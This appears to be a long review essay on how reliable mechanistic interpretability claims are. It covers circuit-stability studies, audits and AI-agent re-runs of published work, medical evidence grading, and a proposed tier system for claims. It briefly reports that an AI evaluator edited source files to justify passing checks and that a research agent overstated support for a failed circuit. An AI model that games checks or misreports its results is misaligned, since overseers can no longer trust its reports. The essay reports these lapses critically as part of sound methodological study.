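Varying a method's settings and adding a second method catch different mistakes. All of Mahale's analyses estimated importance from gradients and judged circuits by ablation. Even if they had all agreed, they could have shared an error, such as underestimating a component because the ablation also removed another component that offsets it. Examining the attention heads' outputs might reveal such an error. But agreement between a probe and a patching experiment means little if the researcher tried many settings of each and reported the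 pair that agreed. To prevent both problems, a standard has to require both kinds of check.

Only some settings belong in a test of stability. Replacing activations with zeros and replacing them with averages can define different tasks, so a claim may depend on one of these ablations as long as the dependence is stated. The sample of prompts and the method of estimating importance should not change what the claim means, so the claim should hold when they change. Mahale treated all the ablations as interchangeable and so may have counted some changes of task as contradictions. This cannot explain most of the disagreement, because the flip rate was still 70.1% among analyses with the same ablation.

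Researchers can also improve a claim by repeating the search. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* recommends running it several times and keeping the connections that most runs select, which raised accuracy by about five percentage points. The resulting claim covers fewer connections but is less likely to depend on chance in a single run.

The filability rule lets the person making the claim choose which settings to include, and a narrow range makes agreement easy. Mahale requires a citation for every setting, which makes the choice visible but does not prevent a selective one. A standard could prevent this by fixing the list of settings in advance. The list would have to be short, because extracting the 75 Pythia circuits took about 736 hours of GPU time, and the largest Pythia model used has only 1.4 billion parameters.

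## Audits and re-runs of published interpretability work

Mahale showed that one circuit claim can change with the analyst's settings, but a result from a single model and task is weak evidence about the rest of the literature. In 2026, several groups examined larger samples of interpretability research. Two compared the claims in papers with the evidence behind them, and two others had AI agents redo parts of the research.

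### Validation scores and causal claims

Lin and Liu base their disclosure standard partly on their audit of ten papers, none of which had a section on identification assumptions. They chose the papers deliberately, to cover circuits, SAEs, causal abstraction and probing. Besides the treatment of assumptions, one person coded each paper on three points:

1. Does the abstract make a causal claim? All ten did, eight of them only by implication, and none gave a basis for it.
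2. Does the paper include a test that could prove the claim wrong? None did, according to the coder, though three examined how sensitive their results were.
3. Does the paper treat a validation score as causal support? Five did, and three others added caveats without separating the two. The remaining two, by Makelov and colleagues and by Canby and colleagues, kept them apart, but both had set out to show how such scores can mislead.

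A validation score, such as faithfulness, measures how well an explanation does on a test. Identification is the argument that the result supports this explanation rather than a rival one. Lin and Liu sum up the distinction as "Validation is not identification" and illustrate it with four common methods.

| Method | Score that papers report | What the score leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Change in the logit difference | The effect may have travelled through a parallel route that is normally inactive |
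| Steering with SAE features | Change in behaviour when a feature is made stronger | The feature has an effect but may not be a basic unit of the model |
| Causal abstraction | How often the network matches the algorithm | The search may have found a spurious mapping |
| Probing with ablation | Change in behaviour after the ablation | If nothing changes, the information may be spread across parts that the ablation missed |

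Makelov and colleagues' toy network is an example of the first row, because the patch scored perfectly but the claim was false. Repeating the patch on more inputs would have produced more perfect scores, but patching each internal value separately would have exposed the mistake.

The last row concerns the opposite error, in which a researcher rejects a true claim.

### The protocol applied to one circuit

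Lin and Liu take their remedy from econometrics, where researchers who claim a causal effect are expected to state the assumptions behind it. That custom has not ended disputes among economists, but it gives critics something definite to attack. Lin and Liu illustrate their protocol with the paper on the Mary and John circuit. The abstract would state a causal claim and name activation patching as the strategy behind it. A numbered section would then list three assumptions, with reasons and evidence for each:

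1. The circuit contains every route the model uses for the task.
2. Patching does not activate parallel circuits.
3. The logit difference captures the behaviour.

Under the protocol, researchers should test each core assumption, analyze what would change if it were false, or describe a finding that would count against it. Lin and Liu recommend testing the first two assumptions.

The protocol's fifth requirement is to discuss how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed. The example omits this discussion, but the backup heads that Wang and colleagues found suggest what it would cover. These heads take over when an ablation removes the name movers, so the second assumption fails for that ablation. The paper could still claim that the three heads copy the name in the intact model, but not that they are necessary.

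Lin and Liu's audit also misdescribes the paper by Wang and colleagues. It says they "never engaged" with parallel pathways, but the paper has a section on the backup heads and introduces its completeness test with an example of two identical circuits running in parallel. The audit records no test that could have proved the claim wrong, yet the paper reports that its own circuit fails the hardest version of the completeness test. The paper also lists checks on two types of head that the researchers did not have time to run. Lin and Liu also say that ten heads were patched, although Wang and colleagues tested every head and included 26 in the circuit.

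Lin and Liu also misdescribe *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023). They say it attributed behaviour to features in GPT-2 and assumed that these features could not be broken down further. *Towards Monosemanticity* studied a one-layer transformer, not GPT-2, and reports feature splitting as one of its findings. Bricken and colleagues say they are agnostic about whether models are really composed of features.

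These errors do not affect the finding that neither paper has a section on identification assumptions. They suggest, however, that a coder looking for such a section can miss assumptions that a paper discusses, or even tests, elsewhere. For a paper like the one by Wang and colleagues, the protocol would mainly collect in one place material that is now scattered over several sections. That would still help readers, who otherwise have to connect the backup heads with the wording of the main claim themselves.

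Lin and Liu extended the audit to 30 papers, with two coders who saw only each paper's title, abstract, venue, year and type of method. They report that none of the 30 has a section on identification assumptions, but the coders could not have determined this from the abstracts. The coders agreed on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions for only 57% of papers, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.26. Either 19 or 26 of the papers treat a validation score as causal support, depending on how the coders' disagreements are settled.

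Lin and Liu interpret the low agreement as a sign that papers state their assumptions unclearly. It could also mean that the coding rules were unclear, or that abstracts are too short to judge. They acknowledge that the audit cannot estimate how common the problem is and base their argument on the logic of causal claims instead, which is the stronger part of the paper.

They also consider the objection that authors would fill the new section with boilerplate, and reply that reviewer guidance should distinguish real assumptions and tests from perfunctory ones. Authors can avoid the protocol by describing their results without causal language. That is a good outcome if the description is accurate, but the rule then depends on which words count as causal.

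### Claims worded more strongly than their methods

Joshi and colleagues studied those words in their pilot study, which covers 186 claims from 50 papers. They placed each method on one of Pearl's three rungs and each claim on the rung that its wording implies. "Is decodable" belongs to the first rung, "is sufficient for" to the second, and "encodes" or "the circuit" to the third. The score for each claim is

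gap = max(0, rung of the claim − rung of the method)

A probe is on the first rung, so if researchers train one and write that the model "encodes" whether a noun is plural, the gap between their claim and their evidence is two rungs. If they use patching and claim to have found "the circuit", the gap is one rung.

Of the 185 claims that could be scored, 76 had a gap of 1 and 23 had a gap of 2, together 53.5% (95% confidence interval 44% to 63%). The rate was almost the same in abstracts as in the rest of the papers, so lack of space does not explain the gaps. The rate was highest in papers on circuits, at an average of 64%, and lowest in applied work, at 35%.

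Claude Opus 4.5 extracted and labelled the claims under human supervision. A check of 43 claims against the original papers found nothing to correct in 84% of them, and most of the corrections concerned where in the paper a claim appeared. The judgments about wording are less reliable. When Joshi and colleagues had seven language models relabel all the claims, the share with a gap ranged from 34% to 66%. Claude Opus 4.5, one of the seven, found a gap in 42% of claims when working from a fixed prompt, about 12 percentage points lower than in the supervised sessions.

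All seven models assigned a claim's wording to the same rung in only 34% of cases. Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but allows more than two raters, was 0.56, below the preset minimum of 0.6. Even high agreement would have been limited evidence, because the models learned from overlapping texts and may share biases.

The coding rules are also inconsistent with other parts of the paper. They put "encodes" on the top rung, but the checklist for authors in the same appendix treats "X encodes Y" as a claim of association. An author who trained a probe and followed the checklist would therefore have a gap of 2 in the study. The rules also count "the circuit" as a third-rung claim because it implies that no other circuit exists, but the paper says elsewhere that uniqueness is not a matter of rungs. When Joshi and colleagues recalculated the result without the 12 gaps that rested only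 on conventional wording of this sort, the share fell to 47%.

They also coded "may encode" as "encodes" to measure what a hurried reader might take away. That is a sensible way to measure the risk of misunderstanding, but it doesn't measure what the researchers believed.

Joshi and colleagues warn against citing the gap rate as evidence that the findings are untrustworthy. One of the papers they used to calibrate the labels describes an algorithm as fully reverse-engineered. Its method can't establish that much on their scale, yet several groups have replicated its findings. The pilot supports the modest conclusion that strong wording is common and that even capable readers disagree about how strong it is. Finding out how many of the claims are wrong would require repeating the work.

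### Running the code

Peer reviewers rarely have time to run a paper's code. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built an AI agent to do it. The agent, MechEvalAgent, runs on Anthropic's Claude Code and receives the code and data along with the write-up. It works through a checklist with three parts:

- Coherence: whether the conclusions match the recorded results, the code follows the plan, the effects are large enough to matter, and the write-up justifies its choices and reports uncertainty.
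- Reproducibility: whether the code runs and computes what it should, and whether a fresh session without access to the report gets results within 5% of the original ones.
- Generalisability: whether the finding holds for at least one example on another model and one new input, and whether any new method works on a similar task.

Bai and colleagues tested it on 30 projects. Ten were repositories from human researchers, and an AI research agent produced the other 20. Half of the agent's projects tried to replicate known results, including the circuit for Mary and John, and half addressed open questions, such as how a model represents sarcasm. The overall failure rates therefore don't measure how often published interpretability research fails.

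More than 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80% failed at least one coherence check. These figures are high partly because of the scoring. The evaluator ran three times, and a project passed a check only if it passed in every run. If the evaluator wrongly failed a sound project on a check 5% of the time, independently in each run, the project would fail that check overall 14% of the time. There were about ten reproducibility checks, and a project that failed any of them counted towards the first figure. One of these checks penalises duplicated code, which has little bearing on whether a result is true.

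All 20 of the AI agent's projects and four of the ten human repositories failed the item on properly reporting error bars or statistical tests. That is 24 of 30, or 80%, so this item alone could account for the coherence figure. Human repositories passed 79% of all items, only slightly more than the 75–76% for the agent's projects.

Some of the failures were serious. In the replication of the Mary and John circuit, the research agent reported that its evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis, although its circuit's logit difference was −4.2% of the model's, so the circuit slightly favoured the wrong name. In a project on how a model completes acronyms, the agent reported a correlation of 0.66 without mentioning that it had used only the first 20 examples; the full dataset gave 0.72. Among the human repositories, one for a method of erasing knowledge from language models lacked the code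 for its probes and its tests against attacks. A notebook in another would not open because of a missing bracket.

Three authors filled in the same checklists by hand. The evaluator's answers matched theirs on more than 80% of items, and it caught 67 of the 87 problems they had found and reported 51 others. A version that could read the code but not run it matched their answers far less often, so running the code helped. The evaluator took about an hour to check a human repository, while a person took more than three.

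When most items pass, raters often agree by chance, so 80% agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds. Two raters who each passed three-quarters of the items at random would agree on 62.5% of them (0.75² + 0.25²). Only one person judged each project, so the study does not show how often two people would agree. Some of the 51 extra problems may not be real, since no second expert reviewed them. On duplicated code, for instance, the evaluator and the humans agreed only 30–40% of the time.

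In early runs, the evaluator sometimes edited the source files to justify a pass, although its instructions forbade this, and it occasionally altered code it was supposed to copy exactly. Bai and colleagues restricted its access to files and added a separate agent to check the replications.

A successful re-run shows that the code produces the reported numbers. It does not make the interpretation of those numbers right.

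### Reinterpreting published circuits

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 the components of six published circuits and asked it to work out what each component does. The agent could inspect which tokens attention heads attend to, translate activations into likely next words, and run patching experiments on prompts it wrote. It used these tools about 14 times per component. GPT-5 then matched the agent's descriptions to the published ones.

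The descriptions often agreed, and some of the disagreements pointed to problems in the original work. Tigges and colleagues had labelled one head in Pythia-160m a previous-token head, meaning it attends to the token just before the current one. When Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 passages of general text, it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. The label may fit the sentences in the original task better than general text, but in that case it should include that limit. Several heads in a circuit for tracking which object is in which box also did not consistently behave as described.

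Agreement with the published account was also weak evidence. When asked directly, Claude could list the heads in the Mary and John circuit and their roles from memory. During the analysis, it had not mentioned that it knew them, and it had mostly avoided the original terms. A simpler system that received one batch of results and could not run further experiments matched the published descriptions about as well as the agent did.

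To see how much the systems relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed the experimental results with shuffled ones:

result shown = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

Performance dropped sharply once α exceeded 0.7, so the systems were using the evidence. Below that level, performance hardly changed, either because the systems were relying on memory or because they could still detect the pattern despite the noise. Bai and colleagues suspect that memory also explains the research agent's confident verdict on its failed circuit. An AI replication of a famous result is therefore not fully independent of the original.

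Haklay and colleagues also devised a test that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping their parameters should hardly change the model's output. They swapped the parameters of every pair of heads in a circuit and used the size of the change in output as the distance between the two heads. A silhouette score compares each head's distance from its own group with its distance from the nearest other group. It runs from −1 to 1, and a score near 0 means the groups are barely distinct. The published groupings in five circuits scored between 0.02 and 0.21, while random groupings scored between −0.28 and −0.18. So the roles researchers assigned do reflect something in the models, though the boundaries between them are blurred.

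### What counts as a replication

Other fields have measured replication on a much larger scale. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports attempts to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers, each peer reviewed before it began. A claim counted as replicated if the new study found a statistically significant result in the original pattern, and 151 claims (55%) met that standard. The interpretability projects that Bai et al. and Haklay et al. examined are too few and too selectively chosen for a comparable estimate.

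*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) describes Second Look Research, a group that produces open-source replications of interpretability and AI safety research. But a rule like the one in the social sciences would not be enough for claims about mechanisms. The same paper cites two peer-reviewed studies, by Chughtai and colleagues in 2023 and Stander and colleagues in 2024, that proposed competing explanations of the same mechanism in a neural network, both of which seemed credible. To choose between them, a replication would need an experiment for which the two explanations predict different results.

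## How medicine grades evidence and why its hierarchies are disputed

Doctors often have to choose a treatment when studies of it differ in design and disagree in their results. Since 1979, medical organisations and researchers have published many schemes for judging how well such evidence supports a claim. Most are evidence hierarchies, which rank evidence mainly by the type of study that produced it. Proposals to sort claims about model internals into tiers build on these schemes, so the long dispute about medical hierarchies is relevant to them too.

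### The Oxford levels

The best-known hierarchies include a one-page table by Howick, Chalmers and colleagues (2011), *The Oxford 2011 Levels of Evidence*. It has a row for each of seven questions, such as how common a disease is or whether a test for it is accurate. For the question of whether a treatment helps, the levels are:

1. a systematic review of randomised trials, or an n-of-1 trial;
2. a single randomised trial, or an observational study with a dramatic effect;
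3. a study that follows treated and untreated patients without randomising them;
4. a case series (a report on treated patients only), a comparison with past patients, or a case-control study, which starts from people with and without the outcome and looks back at their treatment;
5. mechanism-based reasoning, which argues from how the body works to what the treatment should do.

A systematic review gathers all the studies on a question and assesses them together. In a randomised trial, researchers assign the treatment at random, so the groups should otherwise be alike. An n-of-1 trial has one patient, who switches between the treatment and an alternative in random order.

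The order depends on the question. The row on diagnostic tests does not include randomised trials. The best evidence there comes from studies that compare the test with a reference standard, an accepted way of finding out who has the disease.

The Oxford Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine's introduction to its *Levels of Evidence* table compares the levels to five boxes of evidence. A doctor with only a few minutes should first open the box most likely to hold a reliable answer. The introduction warns that the levels are not a definitive judgment of quality, because an observational study with a dramatic effect can be stronger evidence than a review of a few inconclusive trials.

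### GRADE step by step

GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) is the most widely used system for rating a whole body of evidence. Schünemann, Brożek and colleagues (2013) explain in the *GRADE Handbook* that reviewers rate the evidence for each outcome separately. If the doctors in a trial know who received the treatment, this may bias their diagnoses of stroke but would hardly affect their count of deaths. The same trial can therefore give better evidence about deaths than about strokes.

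Reviewers first define the patients, the treatment, the alternative and the outcomes that matter. They then rate the evidence on each outcome as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high and evidence from observational studies at low. They then adjust the rating for the reasons in this table.

| Reason | Meaning | Change in levels |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Flaws in how researchers designed or ran the studies | Down 1 or 2 |
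| Inconsistency | Results differ between studies and nobody can explain why | Down 1 or 2 |
| Indirectness | The patients, treatments or outcomes are not quite the ones in question | Down 1 or 2 |
| Imprecision | The data leave a wide range of possible effects | Down 1 or 2 |
| Publication bias | Studies with unwelcome results have probably gone unpublished | Down 1 or 2 |
| Large effect | The effect is too big for other causes to explain easily | Up 1 or 2 |
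| Dose-response | More treatment goes with more effect | Up 1 |
| Opposing confounding | Other differences between the groups would have hidden the effect | Up 1 |

Observational studies start with a low rating because of confounding. Treated and untreated patients may differ in ways that affect the outcome, and statistical adjustment may not remove all of these differences. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025), part of a simplified guide to the system, suggests considering a one-level increase in the rating if the treatment at least doubles or halves the risk. It suggests two levels if the treatment multiplies or divides the risk by more than five, since few confounders could produce an effect that large.

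A randomised trial can also lose its high starting rating. Schünemann and colleagues describe a single trial of whether an allergy treatment given under the tongue prevents asthma in children. The trial's researchers did not explain how they randomised the children, did not use blinding, and lost track of 21% of the participants. These flaws lower the rating of the evidence from high to low, which is where observational studies start.

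Evidence linking sleeping position to sudden infant death shows how a rating can be raised. Guyatt and colleagues cite a review of observational studies in which the odds of sudden death were 4.46 times as high for babies who slept on their fronts as for those who slept on their backs (95% confidence interval 2.98 to 6.68). The evidence starts with a rating of low. If the studies have no serious flaws, reviewers can raise it to moderate, because the whole interval lies above 2. The estimate is below 5, so it does not qualify for a second increase. Under the Oxford table, the same evidence could be Level 2, 3 or 4, depending on the design of the studies and on whether 4.46 counts as "dramatic".

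GRADE separates certainty about an effect from the strength of a recommendation. High-quality trials show that long-term use of warfarin, a blood thinner, prevents further clots in people who have had one in a deep vein, but it also causes bleeding. Patients weigh these outcomes differently, so Schünemann and colleagues advise only a weak recommendation. No randomised trial has compared prompt with delayed antibiotics for severe infection, so the evidence is low quality. A panel would still very likely make a strong recommendation for prompt treatment, because the benefit clearly outweighs the harm. Such cases are exceptions, since strong recommendations generally require high or moderate certainty (Guyatt 2025, *Core GRADE 7*).

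Reviewers still have to use judgment when they apply GRADE. If a body of evidence has three borderline problems, one reviewer may leave its rating at high and another may lower it to moderate. Schünemann and colleagues accept such disagreements and think GRADE's main merit is that it makes reviewers state their judgments openly.

### Hill's nine viewpoints

The statistician Austin Bradford Hill took a different approach, without levels. Hill (1965), in *The Environment and Disease*, asked when doctors can conclude that something at work or in daily life causes a disease, given that they usually have only an observed association. Hill proposed considering nine aspects of the association:

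- **Strength:** how much more common the disease is among exposed people.
- **Consistency:** whether different researchers find the association in different places and by different methods.
- **Specificity:** whether it is confined to particular people and diseases.
- **Temporality:** whether the exposure came first.
- **Biological gradient:** whether more exposure goes with more disease.
- **Plausibility:** whether current biology can explain it.
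- **Coherence:** whether it fits the known facts about the disease.
- **Experiment:** whether removing the exposure reduces the disease.
- **Analogy:** whether similar exposures have similar effects.

Hill's main example was smoking. Among British doctors, the yearly death rate from lung cancer was 0.07 per 1,000 for non-smokers, 0.57 for those who smoked up to 14 cigarettes a day, 1.39 for 15 to 24, and 2.27 for 25 or more. The smokers' rates were about 8, 20 and 32 times the non-smokers' rate. Any hidden cause that explained this pattern would have to rise in step with smoking, and Hill argued that researchers should easily have noticed it.

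A dose-response relationship can still mislead. Guyatt and colleagues describe studies in which people who drank more coffee had more pancreatic cancer. Smoking explained the link, because heavier smokers also drank more coffee. Shimonovich, Pearce and colleagues conclude in *Assessing causality in epidemiology* (2020) that a dose-response relationship is weaker evidence of causation than many researchers think.

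Hill refused to turn the nine viewpoints into "hard-and-fast rules of evidence". None of them can settle on its own whether a link is causal, and none is required. They help researchers decide whether another explanation fits the facts as well as cause and effect does. Many later writers nevertheless call them the Bradford Hill criteria.

Hill's discussion of consistency also supports using more than one method. Suppose researchers compare how often patients awaiting surgery for a stomach ulcer and patients awaiting a hernia operation report a recent crisis at home. Someone whose marriage has just broken up can put off a hernia operation but not treatment for a perforated ulcer. Crises will therefore seem linked to ulcers even if the two are unrelated, and repeating the study exactly will give the same false result. Hill put more weight on similar results "reached in quite different ways".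 Likewise, rerunning a circuit search many times with the same kind of ablation can repeat an error caused by that ablation.

### What a ranking assumes

The meaning of ranking one type of study above another is not obvious. Jerkert (2021), in *On the Meaning of Medical Evidence Hierarchies*, considers four interpretations and finds two credible: the higher type typically provides stronger evidence, or it does so under ideal conditions. On either interpretation, a particular trial can be worse than a particular observational study. Jerkert concludes that hierarchies are of little help in combining evidence from different sources.

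Defenders can answer the charge that hierarchies are too crude by treating them as rules of thumb, as the Oxford group does, or by adding detailed rules for adjusting the ranks, as GRADE does. Blunt (2015), in *Hierarchies of Evidence in Evidence-Based Medicine*, agrees that both versions survive earlier philosophical criticism, but objects that there is little evidence that the rule of thumb improves care. He also objects that GRADE concentrates on average effects and so neglects how much effects vary between patients, and why. For example, a drug that lengthens half of patients' lives by a year and shortens the other half's by a year has an average effect of zero, the same as a drug that does nothing.

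GRADE partly addresses this, since Schünemann and colleagues tell panels to ask separate questions about groups of patients who differ in important ways. But a panel can only do that once someone has identified the groups. Blunt also objects that many hierarchies assess each study in isolation, although a study's value may depend on what other studies have found. Blunt supports the aims of evidence-based medicine, the movement that promoted these tools, but wants it to replace hierarchies with other ways of assessing evidence.

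The philosopher Jacob Stegenga also argues for abandoning hierarchies, because ranking methods encourages doctors to ignore evidence from the lower ranks. Stegenga would have them weigh all the relevant evidence, much as Hill did. GRADE's own practice gives this complaint some support. Guyatt and colleagues advise reviewers to consider observational studies of a treatment's effect when trials are missing or give low certainty, so reviewers who have good trials can overlook the other evidence. But there is no agreed procedure for weighing everything at once. Two experts may reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence, and without the kind of record GRADE provides, a reader may be unable to tell where their judgments differed.

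### The demand for a mechanism

Another objection concerns the bottom of the Oxford table. In 2007 the philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson proposed the Russo-Williamson thesis, which holds that establishing a causal claim in medicine normally requires evidence of both a correlation between cause and effect and a mechanism connecting them. The two kinds of evidence guard against different mistakes. A correlation may be due to a confounder, and evidence of a mechanism makes that less likely. A known mechanism may have no overall effect because another mechanism cancels it, and evidence of correlation shows whether this happens. If the thesis is right, evidence of mechanism complements trial evidence rather than being an inferior substitute for it.

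Hill had already described an awkward case for this view. Among about 1,000 workers and pensioners of a nickel refinery in South Wales, 16 died of lung cancer and 11 of cancer of the nasal sinuses between 1929 and 1938. National death rates predicted about one death from lung cancer and a fraction of one from nasal cancer. Nobody had identified the substance responsible, yet Hill thought everyone would accept the figures as proof of a serious hazard. He also warned against demanding biological plausibility. Vermin do spread typhus, but a 19th-century essayist had dismissed the idea as ridiculous.

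Defenders of the thesis can reply that it requires evidence that some mechanism exists, not a description of it. There was such evidence at the refinery, where the extra deaths occurred only among workers in the chemical processes, and nobody who started work after the refinery made certain changes in 1923 developed nasal cancer. But this evidence is also statistical, so on this weaker reading a well-designed study of correlations could meet both requirements. On the stronger reading, researchers must know how the cause works, so they would have to reject Hill's conclusion about nickel.

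### What applies to neural networks

Medicine ranks randomised trials above observational studies because doctors can't compare the same patient with and without a treatment. Interpretability researchers can make that kind of comparison by rerunning a prompt with a component ablated or patched. Under GRADE's starting levels, nearly every such experiment would start at high certainty. That rating would be justified for the claim that the intervention changed the output, which is rarely in doubt, but readers couldn't infer from it whether the change reveals what the component normally does.

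The medical scales were not designed to grade claims about mechanisms. GRADE rates confidence in the size of an effect, so it suits a claim like "ablating this head lowers the logit difference by 1.2" but not "this head copies names". The Oxford table includes mechanisms only as weak evidence for what a treatment will do, whereas in interpretability the mechanism is often the conclusion. The low rank is still a useful warning for anyone predicting a model's behaviour from its circuits, because testing the behaviour directly may be more reliable.

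GRADE's practice of raising a rating for a very large effect also works less well in networks. In medicine, ordinary confounders are unlikely to produce such an effect, but in a network the intervention itself can. The misleading patch in Makelov and colleagues' toy network produced exactly the predicted output. GRADE also raises a rating for a dose-response gradient, which is somewhat safer evidence in networks than in medicine. The researcher sets the dose, so it can't be confounded the way coffee drinking was confounded by smoking in the coffee studies, although the effect may still travel along a route the network doesn't normally use.

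The reasons for lowering a rating have closer counterparts in research on model internals. Mahale's analyses were inconsistent, since they placed the same behaviour in early and late layers. Evidence is indirect if researchers test an attention head on template sentences and then describe what it does in general. Publication bias is a risk wherever researchers, unlike Bugaud, report only the hypotheses that worked.

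The Oxford table's separate rows are also worth copying. A probe that serves as an alarm resembles a diagnostic test, so researchers should compare it with a reference standard. An experiment on GPT-2 small is more like an n-of-1 trial. The table's wording leaves the rank of such trials unclear, but Howick, Chalmers and colleagues say in *The Oxford Levels of Evidence 2* that a single one can count as Level 1. Jerkert notes that this ranking makes sense for the patient who took part but not for average effects across a population. Likewise, even excellent evidence about GPT-2 small is only indirect evidence about other language models.

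Separating certainty from recommendations would also help developers. Weak evidence that a model is hiding something may justify a quick further check, just as weak evidence justifies giving antibiotics quickly, but it would not justify a public statement that the model is deceptive.

Medicine also has organisations that do the grading. Schünemann and Higgins report that Cochrane, an international organisation known for its systematic reviews, has adopted GRADE, and Jerkert (2021) cites a list of more than 100 organisations that rely on it. Their teams may spend months or years on one assessment. Agreement on a common system took a long time, and a database by Blunt (2020) has more than 80 entries for hierarchies published between 1979 and 2004. Even GRADE became hard to follow after 20 years of papers. In *Why Core GRADE is needed*, Guyatt (2025) gives out-of-date and poorly organised guidance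 as a reason for the simplified version. Interpretability has no comparable organisations, so researchers who adopted a grading system now would mostly be grading their own claims.

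## Graded tiers proposed for interpretability claims

The project website Mechanistic Validity offers a system for grading claims that a certain component carries out a certain computation in a certain model. Its tiers draw on GRADE and on Hill's nine viewpoints. The site's *Mechanistic Validity Taxonomy* lists its last update as 16 May 2026. The pages are unsigned, and no paper about the framework appears to have come out by early December, so readers don't know whose judgment the grades reflect or whether anyone has reviewed them.

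### Five types of validity

The framework asks five questions about a claim and calls each one a type of validity:

- **Construct:** Is the thing named in the claim a coherent concept?
- **Measurement:** Can we trust the instrument that produced the numbers?
- **Internal:** Does the evidence show that the component carries out the computation?
- **External:** Does the claim hold beyond the conditions of the original experiment?
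- **Interpretive:** Does the evidence justify the story that researchers tell about the mechanism?

According to Mechanistic Validity's *The Five Validity Types*, the first four types come from experimental design in social science and biomedicine. The site added the fifth for accounts that go further than their evidence. The five types contain 27 criteria, such as whether a score has a confidence interval and whether the researchers considered rival explanations.

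The order in which researchers check a claim also matters. *Dependency Order* gives the example of a test in which researchers swap activations and count how often the network behaves as a proposed algorithm predicts. A score of 0.48 means little if a random direction scores 0.44. Researchers should make this comparison before they use the score as causal evidence, and they should establish a result in one model before testing whether it holds in others.

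### The ladder and its weakest-link rule

Mechanistic Validity's *Verdicts* sets out five tiers. Each requires everything from the tiers below it as well as the evidence in this table.

| Tier | Additional minimum evidence | Example claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Proposed | A defined concept, a prediction that could fail and at least one measurement | A feature in GPT-2 small represents nouns |
| 2. Causally suggestive | Ablation changes the behaviour by a meaningful amount, and by more than ablating a random set of the same size | The Mary and John task needs the 26-head circuit |
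| 3. Mechanistically supported | The mechanism produces the behaviour without the rest of the model, ablating it does much less harm to other tasks, and the measurements are reliable and repeatable | The three name movers are necessary and sufficient for copying names |
| 4. Triangulated | Methods with different assumptions agree, the result extends to new kinds of prompt or another model size, and at least two of three predictions succeed | Induction heads continue repeated sequences |
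| 5. Validated (within scope) | All five types of validity pass, every component has a known function, a new numerical prediction succeeds, and the mechanism fails where the claim implies it should | A one-layer transformer does modular addition by a Fourier method, which represents numbers as waves |

A claim moves up only when it meets all the conditions for the next tier. Its weakest type of validity also sets a limit:

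highest possible tier = min(construct, measurement, internal, external, interpretive)

Each term is the highest tier that one type of validity allows. If the five terms are 4, 1, 4, 5 and 5, their average is 3.8, but the claim stays on tier 1. This stops researchers from making up for an unreliable measurement with more experiments of another kind. *Verdicts* says that unreliable measurement keeps a claim at Proposed, but it does not list the other ceilings, so two people who agreed on all five ratings could still choose different tiers.

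### What a noun feature would need at each tier

Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict Tier 1* uses an SAE feature in layer 8 of GPT-2 small as its example and gives two measurements. The feature's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.82 with the direction a probe uses to identify nouns, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Of the 20 passages that activate the feature most strongly, 18 involve nouns. The second figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because researchers usually name a feature by reading those same passages. The site makes this point in *Case Study: SAE Features*.

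The requirements for the higher tiers are general, but for this feature they could look like this:

- **Tier 2.** Researchers ablate the feature and find that GPT-2 gets worse at predicting the word after a noun. Ablating a random feature of similar strength does less damage.
- **Tier 3.** They switch the feature on at a verb, and GPT-2 continues as if it had read a noun. To rule out the possibility that the feature tracks common words, they compare rare nouns with common words of other kinds. They also show that the result holds for other prompts and for an SAE trained from another random seed.
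- **Tier 4.** A method that doesn't use an SAE supports the same account. For instance, an analysis of the model's parameters might show that later heads read this direction. The finding also holds in legal texts and dialogue, or in a larger GPT-2.
- **Tier 5.** Researchers explain how earlier layers recognise a noun and what every later component does with the information. They make a numerical prediction before testing it, and they find the boundary beyond which the mechanism stops working.

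Tier 5, the top tier, requires a complete and correct explanation of a whole circuit. A claim about a single feature can therefore be correct and still not qualify.

The third tier is already hard to apply to a single feature. A feature can't complete a sentence without the rest of the model, so "sufficient" has to mean something weaker for a feature than for a circuit. The case study accepts switching a feature on as partial evidence, but warns that researchers often set features to five or ten times their usual strength, which may push the network into states it never normally reaches. It also reports that two training runs produce rather different features, apart from the strongest ones. It places SAE features as a class between tiers 1 and 2, because many of them may be properties of the SAE rather than of the model.

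### How much two methods must agree

For tier 4, researchers must report how much the components selected by different methods overlap, using the measure that Méloux and colleagues applied to circuits from resampled data. If one method selects 10 heads, another selects 12, and 8 are on both lists, the overlap is 8 out of 14 distinct heads, or 0.57. Under the framework, those eight heads are the robust core, and claims about them count as better supported than claims about all 14.

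Neither *Verdicts* nor Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict Tier 4* sets a minimum overlap. A minimum would have to depend on the size of the circuits, because larger circuits overlap more by chance. Two random selections of 26 heads from GPT-2 small's 144 would share 4.7 heads on average, an overlap of about 0.10. Two random selections of 72 heads would overlap by about 0.33.

*Verdict Tier 4* is stricter about what counts as a second method. It treats two forms of activation patching as closer to a replication, since both depend on the same assumptions about interventions. Yet it lists the core of the Mary and John circuit as a possible tier 4 claim because three searches agree on it: the manual analysis by Wang and colleagues, the automatic method ACDC, and a fast estimate of patching from gradients. All three rely on patching or an approximation of it. Wang and colleagues also examined what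 some of the heads write, which is better evidence of convergence than the searches' agreement.

In a harder case from the project's own experiments, one method selected heads by the structure of their parameters and another by estimated patching effects, and the two selections had almost no heads in common. Mechanistic Validity's *Design Principles* treats such a disagreement as a result to report rather than a reason to drop one method. The site's *Criterion V4 — Alternative Exclusion* allows that either method could be wrong, or that both could be detecting something real but different. It proposes testing which set of heads better matches the algorithm when researchers swap activations.

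### Underdetermined and disconfirmed

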